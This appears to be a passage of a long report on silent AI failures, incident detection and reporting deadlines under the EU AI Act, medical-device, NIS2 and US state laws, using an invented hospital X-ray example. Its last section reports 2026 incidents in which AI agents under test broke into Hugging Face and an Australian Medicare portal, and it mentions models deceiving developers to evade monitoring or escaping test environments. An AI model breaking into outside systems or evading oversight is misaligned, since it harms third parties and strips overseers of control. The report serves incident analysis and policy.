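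Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Wrongly routed requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a customer using Google's service could honestly have said that Claude was working fine.

The out-of-place characters came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an answer to an English question might contain a Thai word. Opus 4.1 had the problem from 25 to 28 August, which fits the 56.5-hour fault mentioned at the beginning. Sonnet 4 had it for another five days.

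The third fault took the longest to explain. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking at random among the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes lost the most probable token, and added a workaround. The engineers later found that some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. They corrected this mismatch on 26 August 2025 and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary by then. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the chips processed together. Turning on debugging tools could change the behaviour, and the same prompt might work once and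 fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Before each release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model by hand, and gave the new version to a small group of users first, but none of these checks exposed the faults. The company says this was mainly because its evaluations were too noisy.

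A small fault is hard to find in an average, as a rough calculation with invented quality figures shows. Suppose 95% of answers are normally good, but only 75% of those from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests sent to the wrong servers, the overall share of good answers falls from 95% to 94.84%. To be reasonably sure of such a drop, a team would have to grade about 330,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it. It would need only about 50 answers from each type of server if it thought to compare short requests by the type of server that handled them.

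User reports were the best evidence Anthropic had, but they were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Together, the faults looked like random decline. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two because the change was standard and the company had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. The privacy controls also made the search harder, especially for conversations that users had not sent in as feedback.

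User reports did eventually help. Anthropic first found the dropped-token fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. After reports of similar trouble with Opus 3, it rolled the change back there on 12 September. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there as well.

Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September and completed the rollout on its own platform by 16 September and on Amazon's by 18 September. It marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, so some Amazon customers may have read that it was resolved before they had the fix.

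Anthropic added a test for out-of-place characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on live systems and to build tools for investigating feedback while preserving users' privacy.

### Later accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI received similar complaints about its programming tool Codex in the autumn of 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) gives the Codex team's account of the investigation. The team changed the tool's feedback command so that an engineer could trace a reported conversation through the whole system, down to the hardware that had run the model. Soon the team was sorting through more than 100 reports a day. It also moved OpenAI's employees to the same setup as outside customers.

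The team found no single large fault. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and the team removed it. A bug that could make the model switch languages in mid-sentence had affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Quality also dropped when the model had to summarise its earlier work several times in long conversations, which is more a limit of the design than a malfunction. Many of the complaints may have had no common cause, which a developer can establish only by looking at individual cases.

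Anthropic has also described the three product changes behind the complaints about Claude in spring 2026:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make answers faster. It reversed this after 34 days.
- On 26 March, it introduced a feature that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came after 15 days.
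- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its messages short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and with which features. Anthropic's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first. Its staff often used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change hid the reasoning bug in most of their test sessions. These faults were in a different layer from those of 2025, so they are not a fair test of the earlier improvements. But customers again noticed first, and Anthropic says the specific, reproducible examples people sent in made the repairs possible.

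The lower reasoning setting was a deliberate choice rather than a bug. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly weaker results but much shorter waits, and it judged the trade worthwhile, but users disagreed. No monitor on the developer's side could have settled the disagreement, because the answer depended on what customers wanted.

Customers can correctly report a symptom but misidentify its cause. One customer who had analysed many Claude Code sessions blamed a February change for reducing the model's reasoning. A member of the Claude Code team who posts as bcherny replied that the change only hid the reasoning from the screen. A customer's report should separate observations from explanations, so that a mistaken theory doesn't discredit good data.

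### Ownership, on-call duty and contracts

Someone at each end has to be responsible for the channel. At the hospital, this could be the technician on duty, with a named deputy. The vendor needs an engineer on call who can issue an advisory or a rollback without waiting for a meeting. OpenAI first gave the Codex problem to a temporary squad with no other duties, then set up a permanent team for it.

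If the vendor answers only during office hours, a report sent at 6 pm on Friday waits 63 hours, until 9 am on Monday. Scanner 3 takes about 65 X-rays in that time. The hospital can buy faster support, but it also needs a fallback it can use without the vendor's help or permission.

The purchase contract is the best place to settle such things, since a hospital has less influence after it has paid. Besides advance notice of updates, it could specify:

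- a contact who answers at any hour, with a response time for each level of severity
- which data the vendor receives, and how long it keeps them
- the hospital's right to switch off the model or return to an earlier version
- a duty to warn the hospital about faults that other customers report

The last of these costs the vendor some embarrassment, which is a reason to put it in writing.

### Articles 26(5) and 72 of the EU AI Act

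EU law sets duties for both providers and deployers. Under Article 26(5), a deployer must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. AESIA's guide mentions suspension only for a deployer that can't reach the provider. The article has no such condition, so a hospital that sees a risk should suspend use even if it has reached the provider.

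Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks, and to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. They must follow a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. This wording allows a hospital, for example, to send telemetry to the provider but doesn't require it to, so the contract between them remains important.

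The two articles start to apply at different times. A law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties of providers and deployers to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes medical devices among these products. Yet their providers have had to comply with Article 72 since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. If the X-ray model counts as a high-risk medical device, the vendor's duty to gather data begins two years before the hospital's duty to supply warnings. How much this matters in practice is unclear, because the Act covers systems sold before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards,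 according to Legal 500.

The same law removed a binding template for monitoring plans. The text on EUR-Lex instead requires the European Commission to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. According to a document on IPEX, an information exchange between EU parliaments, guidelines on monitoring and on responsibilities along the supply chain are still being prepared.

Until then, AESIA's guide is one of the more practical aids, although it isn't binding and predates the change in the law. AESIA asks for a plan that covers continuous monitoring, periodic tests, incident reports, communication with users, training and adaptation to change. AESIA also advises that the monitoring system should send regular messages when all is well, so that people can notice if monitoring stops. The provider should keep old test results, because accuracy that slips from 99.8% to 99.6% and then 99.2%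 shows a trend even if the minimum is 98%. For a system that recommends staff for promotion, AESIA suggests that experts continue to assess some employees without it, so that their choices can be compared with the system's.

### The developer's data and the customer's secrets

The vendor would find faults most easily if it received every X-ray and every report. But patients have good reason to object, and the hospital would be sharing sensitive records with another company to catch faults that may never occur. If the vendor receives nothing, it depends on busy people to notice problems and report them.

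Much of the information a developer needs is not confidential. In hindsight, Anthropic could have found its routing fault by counting short requests on servers meant for long ones, without anyone reading a conversation. Software could also have counted answers containing characters from a script that the question didn't use. The fault that dropped tokens would have been harder to find by counting.

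The hospital therefore needs to send images only with fault reports, not with its daily summaries. A user who reports a fault both warns the vendor and gives it permission to look at the case. If even a single image is too sensitive to share, the hospital can run the vendor's test program on its own computers and send back only the result.

Summaries can still reveal data about a single hospital. Only one hospital in the vendor's table combined scanner software 8.2 with conversion program 4.9, so anyone who knows which hospital uses that combination can read its average score from the table. An advisory can leave such figures out, because other customers need to know only which combination is faulty.

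### Open-weight models

Makers of open-weight models publish the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download a model and run it. If the hospital ran a ranking model on its own computers, the images would never have to leave the building. The maker also couldn't change the model overnight, as happened to Claude's users, and the hospital could keep an old version for as long as it liked.

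The maker of a downloadable model may not know that a hospital is using it. It receives no telemetry, so it can't see when five hospitals have the same fault. It can publish an advisory, but this reaches only those who look for it. It can also withdraw the file from its website, but this doesn't affect copies already in use. Many users also compress a model or train it further, so two hospitals may run different models under the same name. A fault report should therefore include a digital fingerprint of the model file and a list of the changes made to it.

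The hospital would also run the model on its own servers and software, and all three of Anthropic's 2025 faults arose in this kind of work. A fault there might affect nobody else, so the maker couldn't find it even if it tried. A hospital that builds a ranking system from an open-weight model and puts it into service under its own name may also count as the provider in law, and would then have the monitoring duty in Article 72.

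Hospitals could restore part of the link themselves by paying a company to maintain the model or by sharing a daily table of versions and average scores. Ten hospitals sharing such a table could have found the clash between the scanner software and the conversion program if at least one still used the old version.

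## Which incidents must be reported to authorities, and how soon

Ten hospitals that share a table of software versions can warn one another, but they can't warn an eleventh that none of them knows about. An authority can find that hospital, provided that somebody tells the authority about the fault. Few people report such faults voluntarily, so lawmakers have made some reports compulsory. Each of these duties has to settle six points:

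- who must report
- which authority receives the report
- which harm counts
- what starts the clock
- how long the clock runs
- whether an incomplete first report is acceptable

The length of the time limit means little without the other five. For example, a 72-hour limit that starts after the organisation's three-week investigation allows a later report than a 15-day limit that starts before it.

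### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk AI system responsible for reporting incidents. Roughly, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product such as a medical device, is a safety part of one, or helps with sensitive decisions such as hiring and lending. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, including providers based outside Europe. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) in the country where the incident happened.

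Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- (a) a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for software that only advises people. The invented hospital's model changes the order in which radiologists read X-rays, and a patient may be harmed if their X-ray is read late as a result. Without "indirectly", the provider could argue that the radiologists, not the model, caused the harm.

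The words "leads to" narrow the definition. If the scanner fault delays 40 urgent X-rays and all 40 patients recover fully, that is a near miss, which category (a) doesn't cover. Degraded answers from a chatbot, however many users receive them, don't count either unless one of the four harms follows. Category (b) also has a high threshold. A six-hour power cut is serious, but a provider could argue that it was reversible.

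### Fifteen days, ten days or two

The full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets three limits:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the interests of people in several member states.

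These are outer limits, and the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Suppose a provider learns of an injury on 1 March and establishes from its logs on 4 March that a link is reasonably likely. It must report on 4 March, and would be late if it waited until the 16th. For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

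A provider therefore doesn't need to know the technical cause before it reports. At the hospital, the records of one X-ray might show a dark image, a low score, a long wait and a patient who got worse in the meantime. That is probably enough to establish a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, even before an engineer has looked at the conversion program. The link is harder to judge when several AI systems affect one another. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise the Commission's draft guidance for assuming a single culprit.

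The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73* describes the duty as part of an early warning system, but these limits allow up to 22 days between the provider becoming aware of an incident and the authority's first measure, or 17 days if someone has died.

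A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider "immediately". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance interprets this as within 24 hours. This could matter because the time limits in Article 73 run from the moment when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the limit runs from when the hospital becomes aware, and the hospital takes a week to write to the vendor, the vendor loses almost half of its 15 days. The Act doesn't explain when "where applicable" applies. It most likely covers a deployer that can't reach the provider and has to report in its place.

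### The status of the Commission's guidance

Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

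The official texts don't show that this happened. When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the high-risk duties, it still listed the guidance on serious incidents as in preparation. The Omnibus as adopted in July 2026 leaves Article 73 unchanged and doesn't mention the guidance. The 24-hour rule for deployers is therefore best treated as the Commission's provisional reading. Even if the guidance were final, the courts would still decide what the Act means.

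### When Article 73 starts to matter

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date, although the high-risk duties are delayed until December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of providers and deployers. Article 73 is in a different chapter.

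The reporting duty in Article 73 may not yet bind anyone in practice, because Article 111(2) exempts systems sold before the new date in December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption frees providers of every high-risk system in use today from Article 73 as well as from the postponed duties. One argument against this reading is that lawmakers could easily have postponed Article 73 by name and didn't. But the duty is hard to enforce while the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply.

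The exemption can last a long time because the European Union extends it, in the law's explanatory recitals, to later copies of the same type and model. If the vendor sold one copy of its X-ray software before August 2028, it could sell the same version to new hospitals in 2030 without the duty. The exemption would last until the vendor significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

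Article 73 does not cover some products. The AI Act leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to the laws on those products. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group, but requires the Commission to add matching rules to the EU's machinery law, including rules that reflect Article 73. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028. If a factory robot then injured someone because its learned safety component failed, the incident would have to be reported under the machinery law.

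### Reports to the AI Office

The Omnibus also changes who receives some of the reports, but not the time limits. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company, or the same group of companies, that developed the model. It also has sole responsibility for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that providers of both kinds of system send their serious-incident reports to the AI Office.

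A company that sells a hiring assistant based on its own language model reports incidents to the AI Office. A start-up that builds the same assistant on another company's model reports them to the national authority. National authorities also handle incidents involving medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, and certain systems for police, border control, banks and courts, whoever made the model.

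The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an assistant from a provider in Ireland seriously harms someone in Portugal, the report goes to the AI Office, which forwards it to the Irish authority. Under the ordinary rule, the Portuguese authority would have received it first. The new paragraph doesn't itself require anyone to inform Portugal, although the Act's general rules on cooperation may lead to Portugal being informed.

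### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, rather than finished systems. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The postponement of the high-risk rules doesn't affect this duty. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and one set of questions was about how providers monitor their models after release.

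The article gives no number of days. The general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, fills the gap. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists limits that match the code:

| Incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
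| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Three of the four initial deadlines also appear in Article 73, but that article has no five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches and no fixed schedule of updates. The European Commission (2025) states that its draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover Article 55.

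The definition in Article 3(49) fits models poorly because it refers to an AI system that has led to harm. A model that escapes a test environment may not be part of any product and may have harmed nobody yet. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that one such case in July 2026 was reportable but the next may not be.

### Medical devices

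For medical devices, Article 73(10) limits the AI Act's reporting duty to category (c), breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries are covered by Article 87 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which the manufacturer must report to the national authority for medical devices. The deadline is generally 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. The manufacturer may send an incomplete report first.

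The definition of harm is wider than in the AI Act. A serious incident is one that led, "might have led" or might still lead to death or a serious decline in health. The delay to the 40 patients, who all recovered, would count here if any of them could have died. A manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must still report it within the time limit.

Article 88 also requires the manufacturer to report a statistically significant rise in the number or severity of less serious incidents if the rise could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. Stream monitors are suited to detecting such a rise, but the manufacturer must know the usual number of incidents. For example, a misranked X-ray that delays a patient with a sprained wrist isn't a serious incident, but three times the usual number of such cases in a month might be a reportable trend.

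The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives medical device manufacturers 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury to which a device may have contributed. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The limit falls to five working days if the problem requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

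Hospitals in the United States must also report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. The EU regulation leaves any such duty to the member states, which must at least encourage health workers and patients to report.

### Automated vehicles

US carmakers and operators of automated cars must report crashes under a standing order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Under the June 2025 version, they have five days to report the more serious crashes, such as those in which someone died or went to hospital for treatment, or an airbag inflated. They report some less serious crashes monthly.

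The order covers a crash if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the impact, even if the system had no link to the crash. This avoids the argument about causes that takes up much of Article 73. A company can usually tell from the car's log within minutes whether the system was on, whereas the Tempe investigation took more than a year to establish why the car hit the pedestrian. NHTSA also receives reports about crashes in which another driver was entirely at fault, and has to separate those out itself.

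The rule works because a crash is easy to recognise. There is no equally simple test for a ranking model, because radiologists use it for every X-ray and some patients get worse whatever the model does.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

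- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law links to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

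Every kind except the last requires actual harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft alone doesn't meet the first definition.

A developer must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The report goes to whichever authority is suited to the danger, such as the police. This need not be the Office of Emergency Services, because an office that collects reports can't evacuate a building. Developers need the right telephone numbers in advance, because 24 hours is little time to find out who is responsible for, say, a threatened water supply in another county.

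New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement. She signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's reporting period is one fifth as long as California's, but it may start later. Suppose a developer discovers strange behaviour on 1 March and needs 14 days to determine that it was a safety incident. The New York report is due on 18 March. If California's period starts with the discovery on 1 March, the report there is due on 16 March.

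### Staged reports of cyber incidents

Cybersecurity law solves the conflict between speed and completeness by asking for several reports. The EU's NIS2 directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, including many hospitals. After becoming aware of a significant incident, an organisation must:

1. send an early warning within 24 hours, indicating whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries may be affected
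2. send a notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of severity and impact
3. send a final report within a month of that notification, or a progress report if the incident is still going on

An incident is any event, whether or not it is an attack, that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that depend on them. It is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Some near misses therefore count as significant.

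It can be hard to tell whether a silent failure meets the definition of an incident. A model that becomes less accurate because the patient population has changed doesn't compromise any data. But a faulty program that darkens X-rays on their way to the model arguably compromises their integrity, even though the original files are intact. An organisation that is unsure can send the early warning, which takes little work.

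The Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Medical devices are exempt. The reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, the date given in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands*.

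One event can therefore require several reports with different forms and recipients. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point, a website that would forward one report from an organisation to all the right authorities. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run it. SealMetrics, a software vendor, describes a form that adds questions depending on which laws apply, for example on financial resilience for a bank. The website doesn't exist yet. SealMetrics estimates that the proposed law will enter into force in the third quarter of 2027 and that the site will open 18 months later, around the first quarter of 2029. The Omnibus of July 2026 was a separate law and didn't create the website.

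### The duties side by side

| Duty | Who reports to whom | Harm that counts | Clock starts | Limit | Incomplete first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system to a national authority or the AI Office | Actual harm of four kinds | Awareness; report at once if a link is reasonably likely | 15, 10 or 2 days | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the AI Office | Serious incidents | Not specified | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, under the code |
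| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer to a national authority | Actual or possible serious harm to health | Awareness; report at once if a link is reasonably possible | 15, 10 or 2 days | Yes |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturer to the FDA | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause them | Awareness | 30 calendar or 5 working days | Yes, with an explanation |
| NHTSA order | Carmaker or operator to NHTSA | Certain crashes with the system on | Notice of the crash | 5 days, or monthly | Yes |
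| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if danger is imminent | Yes, the developer can amend it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developer to the state | Safety incidents | Determination | 72 hours | Not in the announcement |
| NIS2 | Covered organisation to a cybersecurity authority or response team | Actual or possible severe disruption, loss or damage | Awareness | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | Yes, by design |

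Nearly every regime accepts an incomplete report, so an unfinished investigation rarely justifies reporting late. The regimes differ most on near misses. NIS2 and both sets of medical rules cover events that could have caused serious harm, but Article 73 doesn't, although it is the only provision in the table written for high-risk AI of every kind.

### One X-ray and several clocks

In the invented hospital, X-ray 4711 arrived at 02:14, and nobody read it until 06:50, when a radiologist found a collapsed lung. Suppose this happened on Monday 1 June, before the hospital had a rule that moves dark images up the list, and that the patient died that evening. The technician had learned of the scanner fault from an alarm at 10:42, and the hospital had reported the fault to the vendor at 11:30. On Wednesday 3 June, a radiologist reviewing the death noticed that the model had ranked the X-ray 38th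 of 41. The hospital told the vendor the same day.

In the EU, assuming that the model is a medical device and that its new duties already apply, the deadlines might be:

| Report | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's early warning under NIS2, if the fault counts as a significant incident | 1 June, 10:42 | 2 June, 10:42 |
| Hospital's NIS2 notification | 1 June, 10:42 | 4 June, 10:42 |
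| Vendor's report of the death under the Medical Device Regulation | 3 June | 13 June |
| Vendor's report of the death under the AI Act | – | None, because of Article 73(10) |

The 13th is the latest possible date, but the vendor must report immediately once it suspects a link between the software and the death, which could easily be on 3 June. The scanner's manufacturer may also have to report, because its software update changed the image format, though it might not know that the hospital feeds the images to a ranking model.

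In the United States, the hospital would have until 17 June to report the death to the FDA and the vendor, and the vendor would have until 3 July to report it to the FDA. California and New York would not require a report, since a model that ranks X-rays is far too small to be a frontier model.

If the patient had recovered fully, the vendor would still have to report the incident in the EU, because the delay might have led to a death, but would have 15 days to do so.

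If scanner 3 were in a clinic whose patients mostly belong to one ethnic minority, the fault would delay that group's care far more than other patients'. If this breached EU rules against discrimination, the vendor would also have to report it under the AI Act within 15 days, and the authority would pass the report to the bodies that protect fundamental rights. The vendor would be unlikely to notice such a breach from brightness and scores alone. Somebody would have to compare waiting times between ethnic groups, and the hospital may have good reasons not to send the vendor data on ethnicity.

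Suppose the same kind of fault affects a program that only suggests the order in which the hospital's IT staff answer requests. A request about a broken heart monitor waits for a day, and nobody is harmed. The program is probably neither a medical device nor a high-risk AI system, so the fault triggers no reporting deadline under the AI Act or the medical device rules. NIS2 might still apply if the disruption could have become severe.

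### When an organisation becomes aware

Nearly all these deadlines run from when somebody learns of the incident, but the laws word this differently. The AI Act uses "becomes aware" without defining it. Under the FDA's rules, a manufacturer is aware as soon as any of its employees has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. A support engineer who reads the hospital's message at 11:30 therefore starts the 30 days if the message suggests a serious injury, even if no manager hears of it until Friday. For the five-day report, the information must reach someone with suitable responsibilities. The FDA expressly includes trend analysis as a source, so a chart from a stream monitor can be enough.

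EU data protection authorities use a later starting point for breaches of personal data. Their guidelines consider an organisation aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised such data. It may investigate briefly first. Under that test, the hospital's alarm at 10:42 was arguably only a reason to investigate.

Monitoring records help to settle such arguments because they show who knew what, and when. For X-ray 4711 they might read:

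| Time | Record | What a person knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 02:14 | Software logs a dark image and a low score | Nothing, since nobody had seen the log |
| 1 June, 06:50 | Radiologist reports a collapsed lung | The patient's condition, but not the fault |
| 1 June, 10:42 | Technician opens the alarm | The fault, but not the patient's condition |
| 1 June, 11:30 | Vendor's engineer reads the fault report, with X-ray 4711 as an example | The fault and an urgent case it delayed |
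| 3 June, 15:00 | Hospital tells the vendor about the death | The fault, the delay and the death |

Nobody knew about both the low score and the death until the hospital prepared its fault report. But the vendor knew from 11:30 that its software had given a low score to a collapsed lung, which is arguably a serious incident under the Medical Device Regulation even without the death. A cautious vendor would therefore also count the ten days for reporting the death from 1 June, and report by 11 June instead of 13 June.

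If the hospital's software had automatically matched the radiologist's findings with the model's scores, someone could have received an alarm showing both soon after 06:50. This might have helped the patient little, but the reports to the authorities could have started four hours earlier. In a silent failure that lasts for weeks, this matching could save far more time.

It is risky for a vendor to claim it was unaware of a problem because nobody had read the log, even though an unread entry is hard to call awareness in the ordinary sense. An authority that finds six weeks of low scores in the vendor's database will ask why nobody looked, and the AI Act separately requires providers to analyse such data. An alarm that an employee acknowledged without reading is worse for the vendor, because the record shows that the warning reached a person.

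When a reporting deadline is counted from the day an organisation becomes aware of an incident, an organisation that monitors less can report later. If a fault harms its first patient on 1 March and the vendor becomes aware 42 days later, a report under the 15-day limit can reach the authority 57 days after the harm and still be on time. A competitor with a good monitor might have to report in the first week of March, and would look worse in any public list of incidents. Counting from the day of the harm would remove the advantage of monitoring less, but organisations could then miss the deadline before they knew that anything had happened.

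An organisation should also record its decisions not to report. For example, a vendor might review a complaint on 3 March, find no sign of harm and write down its reasons. On 20 March, a hospital sends medical records that show a serious injury. The dated note lets the vendor argue that it became aware on 20 March and has until 4 April to report. Otherwise, an authority may count from the first complaint, in which case the deadline passed on 18 March.

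## Whether authorities receive warnings in time to use them

A vendor can report within the legal deadline and still be too late for the authority to prevent much harm. In 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing got into the computer systems of outside organisations. Two of these incidents left a detailed record of who knew what, and when.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Both incidents began in internal tests at OpenAI. In June, an agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The victim, Services Australia, which runs the portal, was itself a government agency. In July, agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

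| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | From 9 July | 19 June |
| Detection | July, by Hugging Face | By 12 August, by OpenAI |
| Notice to the victim | Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | 10 September |
| Notice to authorities | European Commission in July; below California's threshold | Cyber security agency on 15 September, Prime Minister's office about 19 September |
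| Publication | Late July | 24 September |

Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* gives the start date of the attack on Hugging Face and reports that the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), Hugging Face announced the intrusion and OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. On 31 July, just after Anthropic disclosed three similar cases, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission therefore had its warning less than three weeks after the attack began.

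The AI Office could do little with the warning at first, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the office later judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover a model that is still in testing. A Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Act applies once the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

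Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) provides most of the Medicare dates, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past test and training runs. At 2:42 am on 10 September, it emailed a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email at 2:12 pm the next day, nearly 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September, and the agency informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre that day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

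The agent had read non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

### Where the 83 days went

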